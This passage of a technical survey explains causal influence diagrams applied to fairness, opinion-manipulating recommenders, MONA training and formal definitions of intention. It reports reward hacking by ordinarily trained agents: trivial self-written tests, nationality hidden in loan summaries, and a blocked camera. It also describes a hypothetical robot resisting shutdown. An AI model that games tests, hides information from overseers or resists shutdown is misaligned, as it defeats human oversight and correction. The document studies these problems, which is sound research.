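| Prediction under zero-one loss | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Squared error introduces nothing, while zero-one loss introduces a variation of 0.588. The data and the features are identical in both cases.

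The graphical criterion for arbitrary loss functions requires a feature that is requisite, meaning that an optimal predictor may need it, and that is connected to the sensitive attribute, such as gender, by an open path. If no such feature exists, some optimal predictor uses only features that are independent of the attribute, so its average prediction is the same for both groups. Ashurst and colleagues also prove that the criterion is complete by constructing a model, for every graph that meets it, in which all optimal predictors introduce variation. The open path can be non-causal, as when gender and the feature share a cause, whereas a response incentive requires a directed path from gender to the prediction.

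Such features are common, so the criterion excludes little. It becomes stricter for loss functions under which the best prediction is the expected label given the features, such as squared error and cross-entropy. For these, the average prediction for group a is

$E(\hat{Y} | a) = E(E(Y | features) | a) = E(E(Y | features, a) | a) = E(Y | a)$

provided that the middle step is valid. It is valid if knowing the attribute adds nothing to the features. That happens when the features block every path from the attribute to the label, as the degree does in the hiring example. It also happens, trivially, when the attribute is itself one of the features. In either case each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the model introduces no variation. An incentive can therefore arise only if the predictor lacks the attribute and would benefit from having it.

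### Why it can help to include gender

The paper illustrates this with a music course. Men and women have equal aptitude and pass the final test at equal rates, 95% for people with high aptitude and 5% for the rest. The model predicts the final result from a biased initial test. All men with high aptitude pass the initial test, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. 5% of people with low aptitude pass it.

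So 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test. A model trained with squared error on this test alone predicts 0.905 for those who pass and about 0.1 for those who fail, which makes the average prediction for women 0.04 lower although the labels have no gap. With zero-one loss, the difference is 0.05. The test result alone doesn't show whether a failure reflects low aptitude or the bias of the test. If the model is also given gender, it can raise the prediction for women who failed to 0.14, since some of them have high aptitude. Men who failed must have low aptitude, so it can lower the prediction for them to their true chance of 5%. With these corrections, the average predictions for men and women are equal.

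This counts against "fairness through unawareness", the policy of keeping sensitive attributes out of a model. But adding the attribute slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed the initial test, from 0.905 to 0.903, and those with high aptitude may reasonably object. The law may also prevent a developer from using the attribute. And the result guarantees only that the predictions reproduce the gap in the labels, so it doesn't help when the labels are unfair.

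Turning the predictions into decisions can also undo the benefit. If the school accepts everyone with a prediction above 0.5, it still rejects women who failed the initial test, whose prediction is 0.14, and the gap of 0.05 returns. Ashurst and colleagues note that the school would avoid this by accepting each person with a probability equal to their prediction. They add that the problem would also not arise if the task's output were naturally a quantity, such as an insurance payment.

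Adding gender does not make the music predictor counterfactually fair either. A woman with high aptitude who failed the initial test would have passed it as a man, and her prediction would have been about 0.91 instead of 0.14. The remedy is to remove an input in the grade example and to add one in the music example because the two examples use different standards of fairness. The diagrams can show which kind of unfairness a training setup rewards, but the designer has to decide which kind matters.

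Introduced variation also differs from two standard statistical criteria. Separation requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute among people with the same label. Sufficiency requires the label to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction. When the label is binary and predictions lie between 0 and 1, separation rules out introduced variation, because the gap in predictions then equals the gap in labels multiplied by the difference between the average predictions for people who pass and people who fail, which can't exceed 1. But the absence of introduced variation doesn't imply separation. In the hiring example with squared error, women who pass get lower predictions than men who pass, yet the overall gap does not grow.

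With mutual information I as the measure of dependence, the relation becomes an exact equation:

$I(\hat{Y}; A) − I(Y; A) = I(\hat{Y}; A | Y) − I(Y; A | \hat{Y})$

The left side is the dependence the model introduces, and the right side is the violation of separation minus the violation of sufficiency.

### How often the incentive occurs

Ashurst and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how often a graph that passes these tests comes with an actual incentive. They used PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams, to generate random six-node graphs that satisfied the relevant criterion, and drew each node's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution. They took 1,000 samples for each criterion and counted the models whose introduced variation was above 0.01.

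Under zero-one loss, 20% of the models that met the general criterion passed this mark. Under a loss that rewards predicting the expected label, 16% of the models that met the stricter criterion passed it. The number of nodes and the density of arrows made little difference.

Ashurst and colleagues take this as evidence that the incentive arises "a large proportion of the time". It also means that, at that threshold, about four in five of the graphs the criterion flags are false alarms. The frequencies come from randomly generated models, and there is no reason to expect hiring or lending data to resemble those models. Still, the frequencies give a rough idea of how informative a positive result from a graph is, which the safety papers from 2019 to 2021 had not measured for their own criteria. A model that is not optimal because it was trained on too little data could also introduce a gap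 that the graph appears to rule out.

### Which paths count as fair

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen routes. To compute it, change the attribute from $a_0$ to $a_1$, but let only the chosen paths transmit the change. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had under $a_0$. If P is the set of chosen paths, the effect on a variable V is

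$PSE(V) = E(V_{P(a_0 → a_1)}) − E(V_{a_0})$

The natural indirect effect behind the instrumental control incentive is one example.

Fairness researchers usually decide which paths are acceptable and then test for effects along the others. For Berkeley, this meant accepting the path through department choice and rejecting a direct effect of gender. Ashurst and colleagues argue that a path can be fair in the data but unfair in the trained model, and they explain why using an example with invented numbers.

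A model scores applicants' résumés by degree, and it learns from scores that human reviewers gave. The reviewers value maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but they unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. The model sees only the degree. With squared error, its best prediction is the average score for each degree:

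- Maths: 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6
- Statistics: 5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 4.4

The model marks down a statistics degree only because more women study statistics. An auditor who considered degree a legitimate criterion would approve the path gender → degree → prediction.

To detect the problem, the paper compares the effect along a path in the predictions with the effect along the corresponding path in the labels. The path-specific introduced effect is

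$PSIE_P = |PSE_P(\hat{Y})| − |PSE_P(Y)|$

With men as the baseline, giving applicants the degrees that women typically have lowers the share of mathematicians from 80% to 20%. This lowers the average prediction by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 but doesn't change the reviewers' scores, because the reviewers value the degrees equally. The introduced effect through degree is therefore 0.72. The overall gap falls from 2 points in the labels to 0.72 in the predictions, so looking only at that gap would suggest an improvement and miss the introduced effect.

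This can happen even when the labels are fair. Suppose the reviewers reward coding experience instead of gender, coding matters for the job, and men are more likely to have coding experience. If the model can't observe coding experience, it will again penalise statisticians for belonging to a field with more women.

The same reasoning shows a weakness in methods that suppress unfair paths. According to Ashurst and colleagues, Nabi and Shpitser did this by constraining the training objective, and Chiappa did it by correcting the predictions at test time. If the résumé model has access to gender, its best prediction is 6 for men and 4 for women, with no weight on the degree, which directly reproduces the reviewers' discrimination. If the developer then constrains only the direct effect of gender, the model may shift some of that effect onto the degree, along a path agreed to be fair.

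Kilbertus and colleagues proposed blocking paths through proxies, such as a name that reveals gender, but didn't explain how to tell which variables are proxies. An introduced effect is one sign that a variable is acting as a proxy. The graphical criterion for an introduced effect is a directed path, among those chosen, from the attribute through a requisite feature to the prediction. Squared error and similar losses narrow the corresponding criterion for total variation, but Ashurst and colleagues leave open whether they also narrow this one. A path-specific effect is also harder to measure than total variation, which needs only group averages, because it usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact functions.

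### The case against causal fairness

These methods assume that causal fairness is worth having. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) argues that imposing it usually leaves everyone with a stake in the decision worse off, including the groups it was meant to protect.

The paper considers a college with a limited number of places. Its decision makers all want more graduates and are neutral or positive about admitting more students from an underrepresented group, though they differ in how much weight they give to diversity. An admissions policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these decision makers would prefer another policy that fits the same number of places. The paper proves that for almost every probability distribution, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost every", any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness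 or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

The same holds for counterfactual equalised odds, which requires equal admission rates across races among students who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. It also holds for conditional principal fairness, which compares applicants who are alike in how they would fare if admitted and if rejected. Counterfactual predictive parity, which applies only to rejected applicants, is less demanding, and the result does not always hold for it. It does hold in some common cases, including the paper's main example, where the underrepresented group has a lower average graduation rate.

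In that example, a college chooses from a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. Under counterfactual fairness, the best permitted policy is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission. The result is the same if the college must only ensure that race does not affect admission through opportunities and test scores.

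The argument for the lottery starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of the applicants this person might have been in the other racial group. That average can equal the maximum only if everyone in the other group has the maximum chance. Everyone else in the first applicant's group is compared with the same people, so their chance must also be the maximum. The argument assumes that the counterfactual is spread widely enough that a person with one test score could have had any other. A fair policy can still use characteristics that race does not affect, which can have odd results. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age were causally unconnected to race, a fair policy could admit students by age but not by test score.

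The grade predictor in *Agent Incentives* already had this problem, since removing its incentive to be unfair about race meant predicting the same grade for everyone. The criticism therefore applies to using the response incentive criterion to guide redesign. It does not undermine the theorem, which only identifies when optimal policies will be unfair by a given definition. It also does not apply directly to introduced total variation or introduced path-specific effects, which compare predictions with labels and need not be forced to zero. However, switching to non-causal definitions does not always avoid the problem, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for the non-causal version of equalised odds.

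One possible reply is that the results concern decisions, and a prediction is only one input to a decision. This reply succeeds against the dominance theorem, where policies are compared by graduates and diversity, not accuracy. It is weaker against the lottery argument, because the averaging step applies equally well to predicted grades as to admission probabilities.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also state exceptions to the lottery result. If changing an applicant's race would shift the test score by the same constant for everyone, the college could set thresholds for each race that differ by that constant. They consider such uniform effects unlikely. The lottery result also doesn't cover versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages over broad groups instead of people with identical records. Nilforoshan and colleagues still expect policies that satisfy these versions to be dominated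 in most cases, but their theorem requires at least two such groups, so it doesn't apply to a single average over the whole population.

A more basic reply is that none of the decision makers values equal treatment for its own sake. The theorem therefore shows what someone who does value it has to give up, not that this person is mistaken. The better policies also generally use different thresholds for different racial groups, which some people would reject on principle. Nilforoshan and colleagues would put the preference for diversity into the objective and then choose the policy with the best expected consequences. In an influence diagram, that means changing the utility instead of restricting the policy. They admit that it is hard both to estimate the consequences and to find out what people prefer.

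Counterfactual and path-specific fairness also rely on hypothetically changing someone's race or gender, which is not a clearly defined intervention. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that researchers can sometimes study a change in perceived race instead, for example by changing the name on a job application. Introduced total variation avoids this problem because it only compares groups as they are, though someone still has to decide who belongs to which group.

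Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive formulas for the most accurate predictor whose average effect along the forbidden paths is zero, for both squared error and cross-entropy. The formulas show how far the constraint moves each prediction and how much it reduces accuracy. But some constraints can't be estimated even from unlimited observational data. Suppose that gender affects a qualification, and the qualification affects the outcome both directly and through later work experience. To forbid only the direct route from qualification to outcome, the calculation would have to use the value a person's qualification would have if they were a man on one route and the value it would have if they were a woman on the other, and no data contain both values for the same person.

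## Can a system be trained to ignore one route to its goal?

Fairness researchers use path-specific effects to examine the routes that lead into a decision. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies them to the routes that lead out of a decision. The aim is to train an agent that pursues its goal without using some chosen part of the world, such as its users' political opinions, as a means.

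Farquhar and his co-authors preferred an agent with no incentive to influence opinions at all. A more common remedy for a manipulative agent is a better reward, but the designer would then have to write down which opinions are desirable, and the agent would have an incentive to give people those opinions.

### Delicate state

They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. An agent counts as acting deliberately if it influences a variable on which it has an instrumental control incentive (ICI), regardless of how it works internally.

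A good reward can be hard to write for several reasons. The possible values may have no ethical ranking, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. An agent that can alter the program computing its reward may also remove the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid some rewards, such as rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

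Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward is not enough, as the recommender that earned reward only for clicks showed.

### Building the objective

The method changes how training scores the agent's actions:

1. The designer chooses a default action or policy, such as showing neutral posts.
2. The designer computes how the delicate variable would have developed under that default.
3. For each action the agent might take, the designer computes the reward as if the delicate variable had developed in that way, while everything else responds to the action.
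4. Training favours the actions with the highest score.

If Z is the delicate variable, $\bar{a}$ the default and a the action under consideration, the score is

$E(U_{a, Z_{\bar{a}}})$

Subtracting the expected utility of the default gives the path-specific effect of the action along all routes that avoid Z. The subtraction doesn't change which action is best.

In the recommender example, neutral posts are the default, so the score is calculated as if 10% of users were extreme, whatever the agent shows. Polarising posts then score 0.36, as calculated earlier, and neutral posts score 0.54, so the new objective makes the agent switch from polarising to neutral posts.

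It also removes the ICI. The opinion used in the score depends on the default and the random inputs, not on the post the agent chooses, so the model that the agent optimises has no arrow from post to opinion. An ICI on opinion would require a directed path from the post through opinion to the score. Real posts still change real opinions, but as with Q-learning under interruption, the relevant diagram is the one that training in effect optimises.

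When the agent acts repeatedly, the designer has to remove more arrows. Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a delicate part and a robust part, and they remove the arrows that run from the actions and the robust part into the delicate part. Otherwise the agent could still gain by changing something robust that later changes something delicate. The calculation models the agent's future actions using the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

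Simulating a trustworthy default policy is the most principled way to find the delicate variable's values, but it requires a good model of the whole system. A less demanding option is to use a rule for how the variable tends to develop by itself, the simplest being that it keeps its present value. Current-RF optimisation, described earlier as a remedy for reward tampering, applies this rule with the reward function as the delicate variable.

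### Influence without an incentive

An agent trained this way may still change opinions as a side effect. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

The recommender shows what can happen without stability. Suppose moderate users clicked on polarising posts at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If opinions were held at what they would be under neutral posts, polarising posts would score 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, more than the 0.54 for neutral posts. The agent would show polarising posts because users with those opinions already like them, and 60% of users would become extreme, as many as under the original objective.

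Farquhar and colleagues recognise this problem and note that the content a user finds most interesting could also be what radicalises them. Nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, although an example can prove that one is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. That is a hypothesis, and a recommender that reaches people every day could put more pressure on them than they have withstood so far.

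### Two experiments

The first experiment is a toy problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person had stayed on the path. The researchers judged the results by a corrected reward, never shown to the agents, that includes −11 for barging.

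| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after barging by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent does not barge on purpose, but it adapts if the person is already in the river.

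The second experiment used a simulated content recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks whose users had become more predictable.

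Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, since earning loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. They changed the score used for selection and tried all three ways of setting the delicate values. Over 100 random seeds, each version reduced preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing loyalty drift. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two, and no version added more than 15% to training time.

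But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The experiment supports the claim about incentives and also gives an example of an unstable system.

### What the designer has to know

The hardest requirement is a causal model that can be used to compute nested counterfactuals. Experiments can't determine these beyond a single step, because the robust state after the agent's first action affects later rewards directly and also affects the delicate state. The calculation therefore requires two values of that robust state, and no single run contains both. The job qualification in the fairness work presents the same obstacle. A simulator can compute both values, but for real users the designer needs further assumptions.

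An inaccurate estimate still removes the ICI, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. But the resulting policy is worse, because the agent is optimising for a world that differs from the real one.

The default also needs a justification, because it can change which posts are optimal. Suppose the recommender's extreme users clicked on neutral posts at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the default is neutral posts, polarising posts score 0.36 and neutral posts score 0.5. If the default is polarising posts, perhaps because the platform already shows them, polarising posts score 0.66 and neutral posts still score 0.5. There is no ICI on opinion in either case, but the second default makes a polarising feed optimal.

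Finally, the list of delicate variables has to be complete. If posts also make users angry, and angry users click more, a designer who lists only opinions does not block the path post → anger → clicks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a difficult ethical choice, and that beliefs and other mental states are hard to observe.

### Why not penalise every change?

Impact penalties reduce the reward whenever the agent changes a protected part of the world, for whatever reason. They can prevent harm that a path-specific objective allows. In the unstable example, where moderate users like polarising posts, those posts get 0.78 clicks in reality and neutral posts get 0.54. Polarising posts also raise the share of extreme users by 0.5 compared with neutral posts. A penalty of more than 0.48 per unit of that increase would make neutral posts optimal, whereas polarising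 posts would still be optimal under the path-specific objective.

But someone has to set the penalty's size, and a penalty of 0.4 would leave the polarising policy in place. A penalty also creates a new path, post → opinion → penalty, so the criterion again allows an ICI on opinion. If the penalty measures change from users' original opinions, the agent can gain by stopping users from changing their minds for their own reasons. A path-specific agent has no such incentive. The better choice depends on whether the designer is more worried about side effects or about an agent that manages people's opinions.

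### Cutting off the future

The clearest recent use of this reasoning on language models is a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps and that no human notices.

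Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The paper uses causal influence diagrams to show which incentives MONA removes. In ordinary training, the diagram contains a path from the action through its immediate result and later states to later rewards, so the criterion allows an ICI on every later state and reward. Under MONA, later rewards are not utilities for the present action, so the path no longer leads to anything the agent is optimising, and the ICI on everything after the present step disappears. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

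A path-specific objective blocks one variable at every step, while MONA blocks all variables beyond the present step. MONA therefore needs neither a list of delicate variables nor a model of counterfactuals, but it depends heavily on the overseer's foresight.

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on self-written tests but higher on a hidden set of thorough ones.

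In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, and decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for matching that decision and −1 for not matching it, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent roughly reached this limit. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded it by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

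In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. An optimal policy would have mentioned it to collect the extra reward, so this is another case where a trained network departs from the optimal behaviour that incentive analysis assumes.

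The third environment was a grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the original team's released data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start, which suggests that it changes what training rewards rather than only making the agent less likely to discover the cheat.

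The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. This restored the path summary → decision → approval, and the agent again encoded nationality in its summaries. The same can happen if the overseer relies on a prediction market, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward.

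MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. An agent could still carry out a longer hack if the first step earned approval for some other reason. MONA may rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them.

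According to the follow-up post, MONA resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings of single responses, which also optimises approval one step at a time. MONA matters more when developers train models on the outcomes of long tasks. There, the approval would probably have to come from a learned model, whereas the grid experiments computed it from a policy already known to behave well. Heath tried learned approval in the grid. His best run had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His trials were also small, mostly with one random seed and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

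## What does it mean for an AI system to intend an outcome?

In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues treated an agent's influence on a variable as deliberate if the agent had an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it. That shorthand is useful to a designer, but an ICI is a property of the decision problem and has to hold under every optimal policy, so it doesn't explain why a particular agent chose its policy.

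*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows the difference. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and a recommender can see which. The user watches anything that matches this preference, and also anything addictive. Showing people what they prefer and showing everyone addictive material are therefore both optimal policies. To extend the example, suppose that addictive material works by getting users hooked, and that hooked users watch anything. There is no ICI on being hooked, because the first policy is optimal and would do equally well whether or not users were hooked. But a recommender that follows the second policy gets its views by hooking people.

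Ward and his co-authors wanted a definition of intention that applies to this recommender. They define the intention with which an agent acts as the outcomes that gave it a reason to choose one policy over another. This is different from a plan for the future, and it doesn't require a view on whether machines have minds. Older computational theories of intention usually assume the concept without defining it, which makes them hard to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from data.

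### From trolley problems to causal models

The idea came from psychology and used influence diagrams from the start. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) wanted to explain how people distinguish what someone intends from what they merely foresee. They mainly used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and someone can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the man and stops.

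One definition of intent starts by drawing the agent's choice as an influence diagram, finding the best policy and listing the outcomes the agent can foresee. The intended outcomes are a set of these whose deletion from the diagram would change the best policy, provided that no smaller set would also change it. In the ordinary trolley problem, the agent can throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Deleting the man's death changes nothing, since the agent would throw the switch anyway, but deleting the rescue of the five removes the reason to act. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five, and only the collision with the man stops the trolley. Deleting the collision therefore also changes the best policy, so the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

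An experiment compared this model with the judgements of 100 online participants. They read 11 versions of the side-track story, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track, and said whether the agent had thrown the switch in order to kill or to save. The model fitted the averaged answers closely (R = 0.97), and a version with three free parameters instead of five did almost as well (R = 0.95). However, all 11 versions had the same track layout. For the loop layout, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch there less permissible. The close fit is good evidence about how people infer an agent's desires, but much weaker evidence about how they tell means from side effects.

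*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) moved the idea into structural causal models. Its definition fixes a variable at the value the agent's action would give it, rather than deleting the variable, and checks whether some alternative action becomes at least as good. If so, the agent intends to affect that variable. A second step identifies the intended outcome as the best value of the variable that the agent considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the best possible result, so the surgeon does not intend the patient's death even if the patient dies.

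Ward and his co-authors object to the second step. Suppose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends only the views it gets from sleeping users, because those are the best possible outcome, and not the views it acts to get.

### The 2024 definition

Put informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some alternative policy at least as good. The formal version refers to settings. A setting is one complete assignment of values to the model's random inputs. Let π be the policy the agent follows and REF(π) a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in setting e if three conditions hold:

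1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings, with e among those for O.
2. For some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the reference set, $E_{\pi}(U) ≤ E_{\hat{\pi}}(U_{Y_{\pi|W}})$.
3. No smaller set of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the chosen settings W, the variables in Y still took the values its own policy would have given them.

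Y can contain several variables because an agent may need more than one reason to act. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would have persuaded her. An analyst can guarantee all three outcomes together. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but guaranteeing the newsletter would not make keeping the money more attractive, so the third condition excludes it.

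The recommender of polarising posts also meets the conditions. With the invented numbers from earlier, polarising posts get an expected 0.66 clicks and neutral ones 0.54. If neutral posts produced the same opinions as polarising ones, they would get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is more than 0.66, so the change in opinion counts as intended.

The third condition needs more care, because 0.74 is more than the inequality requires. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of user. One kind becomes extreme whatever the recommender shows, five become extreme only if they see polarising posts, and four stay moderate. For simplicity, the utility is the click rate, so the kind of user is the only random input.

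| Opinions guaranteed for | Share of users who are extreme | Expected clicks from neutral posts |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Two of the five persuadable kinds | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Three of the five persuadable kinds | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.74 |

Any three of the five persuadable kinds of user are just enough. Each of the five belongs to at least one such group of three, so the recommender intentionally makes all five extreme. It does not intend the extreme opinions of users who would have held them anyway.

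This calculation keeps the opinions fixed and changes the posts, the reverse of the calculation for an ICI.

Intent and an ICI can each exist without the other. In an earlier variant, extreme users clicked on polarising posts at a rate of only 0.6, so neutral posts were optimal at 0.54, yet there was still an ICI on opinion. If the opinions that neutral posts produce were guaranteed, polarising posts would earn 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33. Neutral posts would still be better, so the recommender does not intend its users to be moderate. For the recommender that hooks people, always showing comedy would normally earn 0.5, but it would earn 1 if users were hooked anyway. Measured against that alternative, the recommender intends to hook its users, although no ICI exists.

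### Influence, causes and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove several results connecting their definition to older concepts. One is that if an agent intends to influence a variable in the 2018 sense, it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes in some setting. The new definition therefore keeps the first step of the old one and replaces only the second.

They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. In simple cases, this means the outcome would not have happened without the decision. The full definition of actual causation, which they take from Halpern, also handles backup causes. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't thrown hers. Her throw is still a cause because Billy did not in fact throw, and if that is held fixed, the bottle would have survived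 without her throw.

The proof relies on the third condition. Suppose the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in setting e. Guaranteeing the outcome there would then make no difference, so a smaller set of settings would be enough, and the third condition would exclude e. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome in e.

Intent depends on the causal relationships in the agent's own model of the world, which can be wrong. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to cause it this way, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else.

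The graphical criterion for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive (ICI), namely a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. This criterion is sound and complete. The proofs are similar to those for an ICI, except that here the third condition excludes a variable with no such path, because guaranteeing its value would not help any alternative.

A designer can remove an instrumental control incentive (ICI) by cutting a path in the causal diagram. This also rules out the corresponding intention, but only if the agent's own model lacks that path. An agent that has learned of a path the designer overlooked can intend to use it.

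### Side effects, means and alternatives

Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends the payment but not the damage to the car, which matches how most people use the word "intend".

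Necessary means count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If someone guaranteed any of these steps, the robot could skip it. The robot therefore intends to resist being switched off, although staying on is only a means to fetching the coffee. Safety researchers worry about instrumental goals of this kind.

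Ends can be harder to capture. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 to her, and studying takes away 1, so she gets 19 by studying. If she were guaranteed only the job, she would still study, because not studying would give her just 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, the job would follow, and she would get 20 without studying. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make her stop studying, so the third condition excludes the job, even though she values it just as much. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that grades bring solves the problem in the 2018 model. In a structural causal influence model, the answer depends on how the analyst represents utility. She intends to get the job if grades and job each have a utility node, but not if one node adds up all her benefits.

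The loop trolley case is equally sensitive to the choice of model. If the model has no separate variable for the collision, so that the man's death itself stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

They also show that what an agent intends can depend on which alternatives are in the reference set. A philanthropist can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, either programme costs him 1, and he chooses the first. If the five schools were guaranteed support whatever he chose, the second programme would earn him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the 8 he gets now, so he would switch. Guaranteeing the four clinics would not make him switch. Under the 2018 definition,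 which uses the best alternative in the whole reference set, he therefore intends to support only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

Ward and his co-authors check minimality against one alternative at a time, so by their wording the agent intends both results even if the set of alternatives includes every option. Adding alternatives can then only add intentions. This solves one problem, but absurd alternatives now produce absurd intentions. For example, if the alternative is a job that would have killed him, a man who takes an ordinary job counts as intending to stay alive.

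A set of alternatives that is too small is a more serious problem for anyone judging a company's product. Suppose the company behind the polarising recommender argues that the only real alternative was to show no posts at all. Showing no posts would earn no clicks whatever opinions users held, so it would do no better even if their opinions were guaranteed to change. By that comparison, the recommender does not intend to change anyone's opinion. If the set also includes showing neutral posts, the recommender does intend it, and the mathematics does not determine whether neutral posts belong in the set.

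### A test based on behaviour

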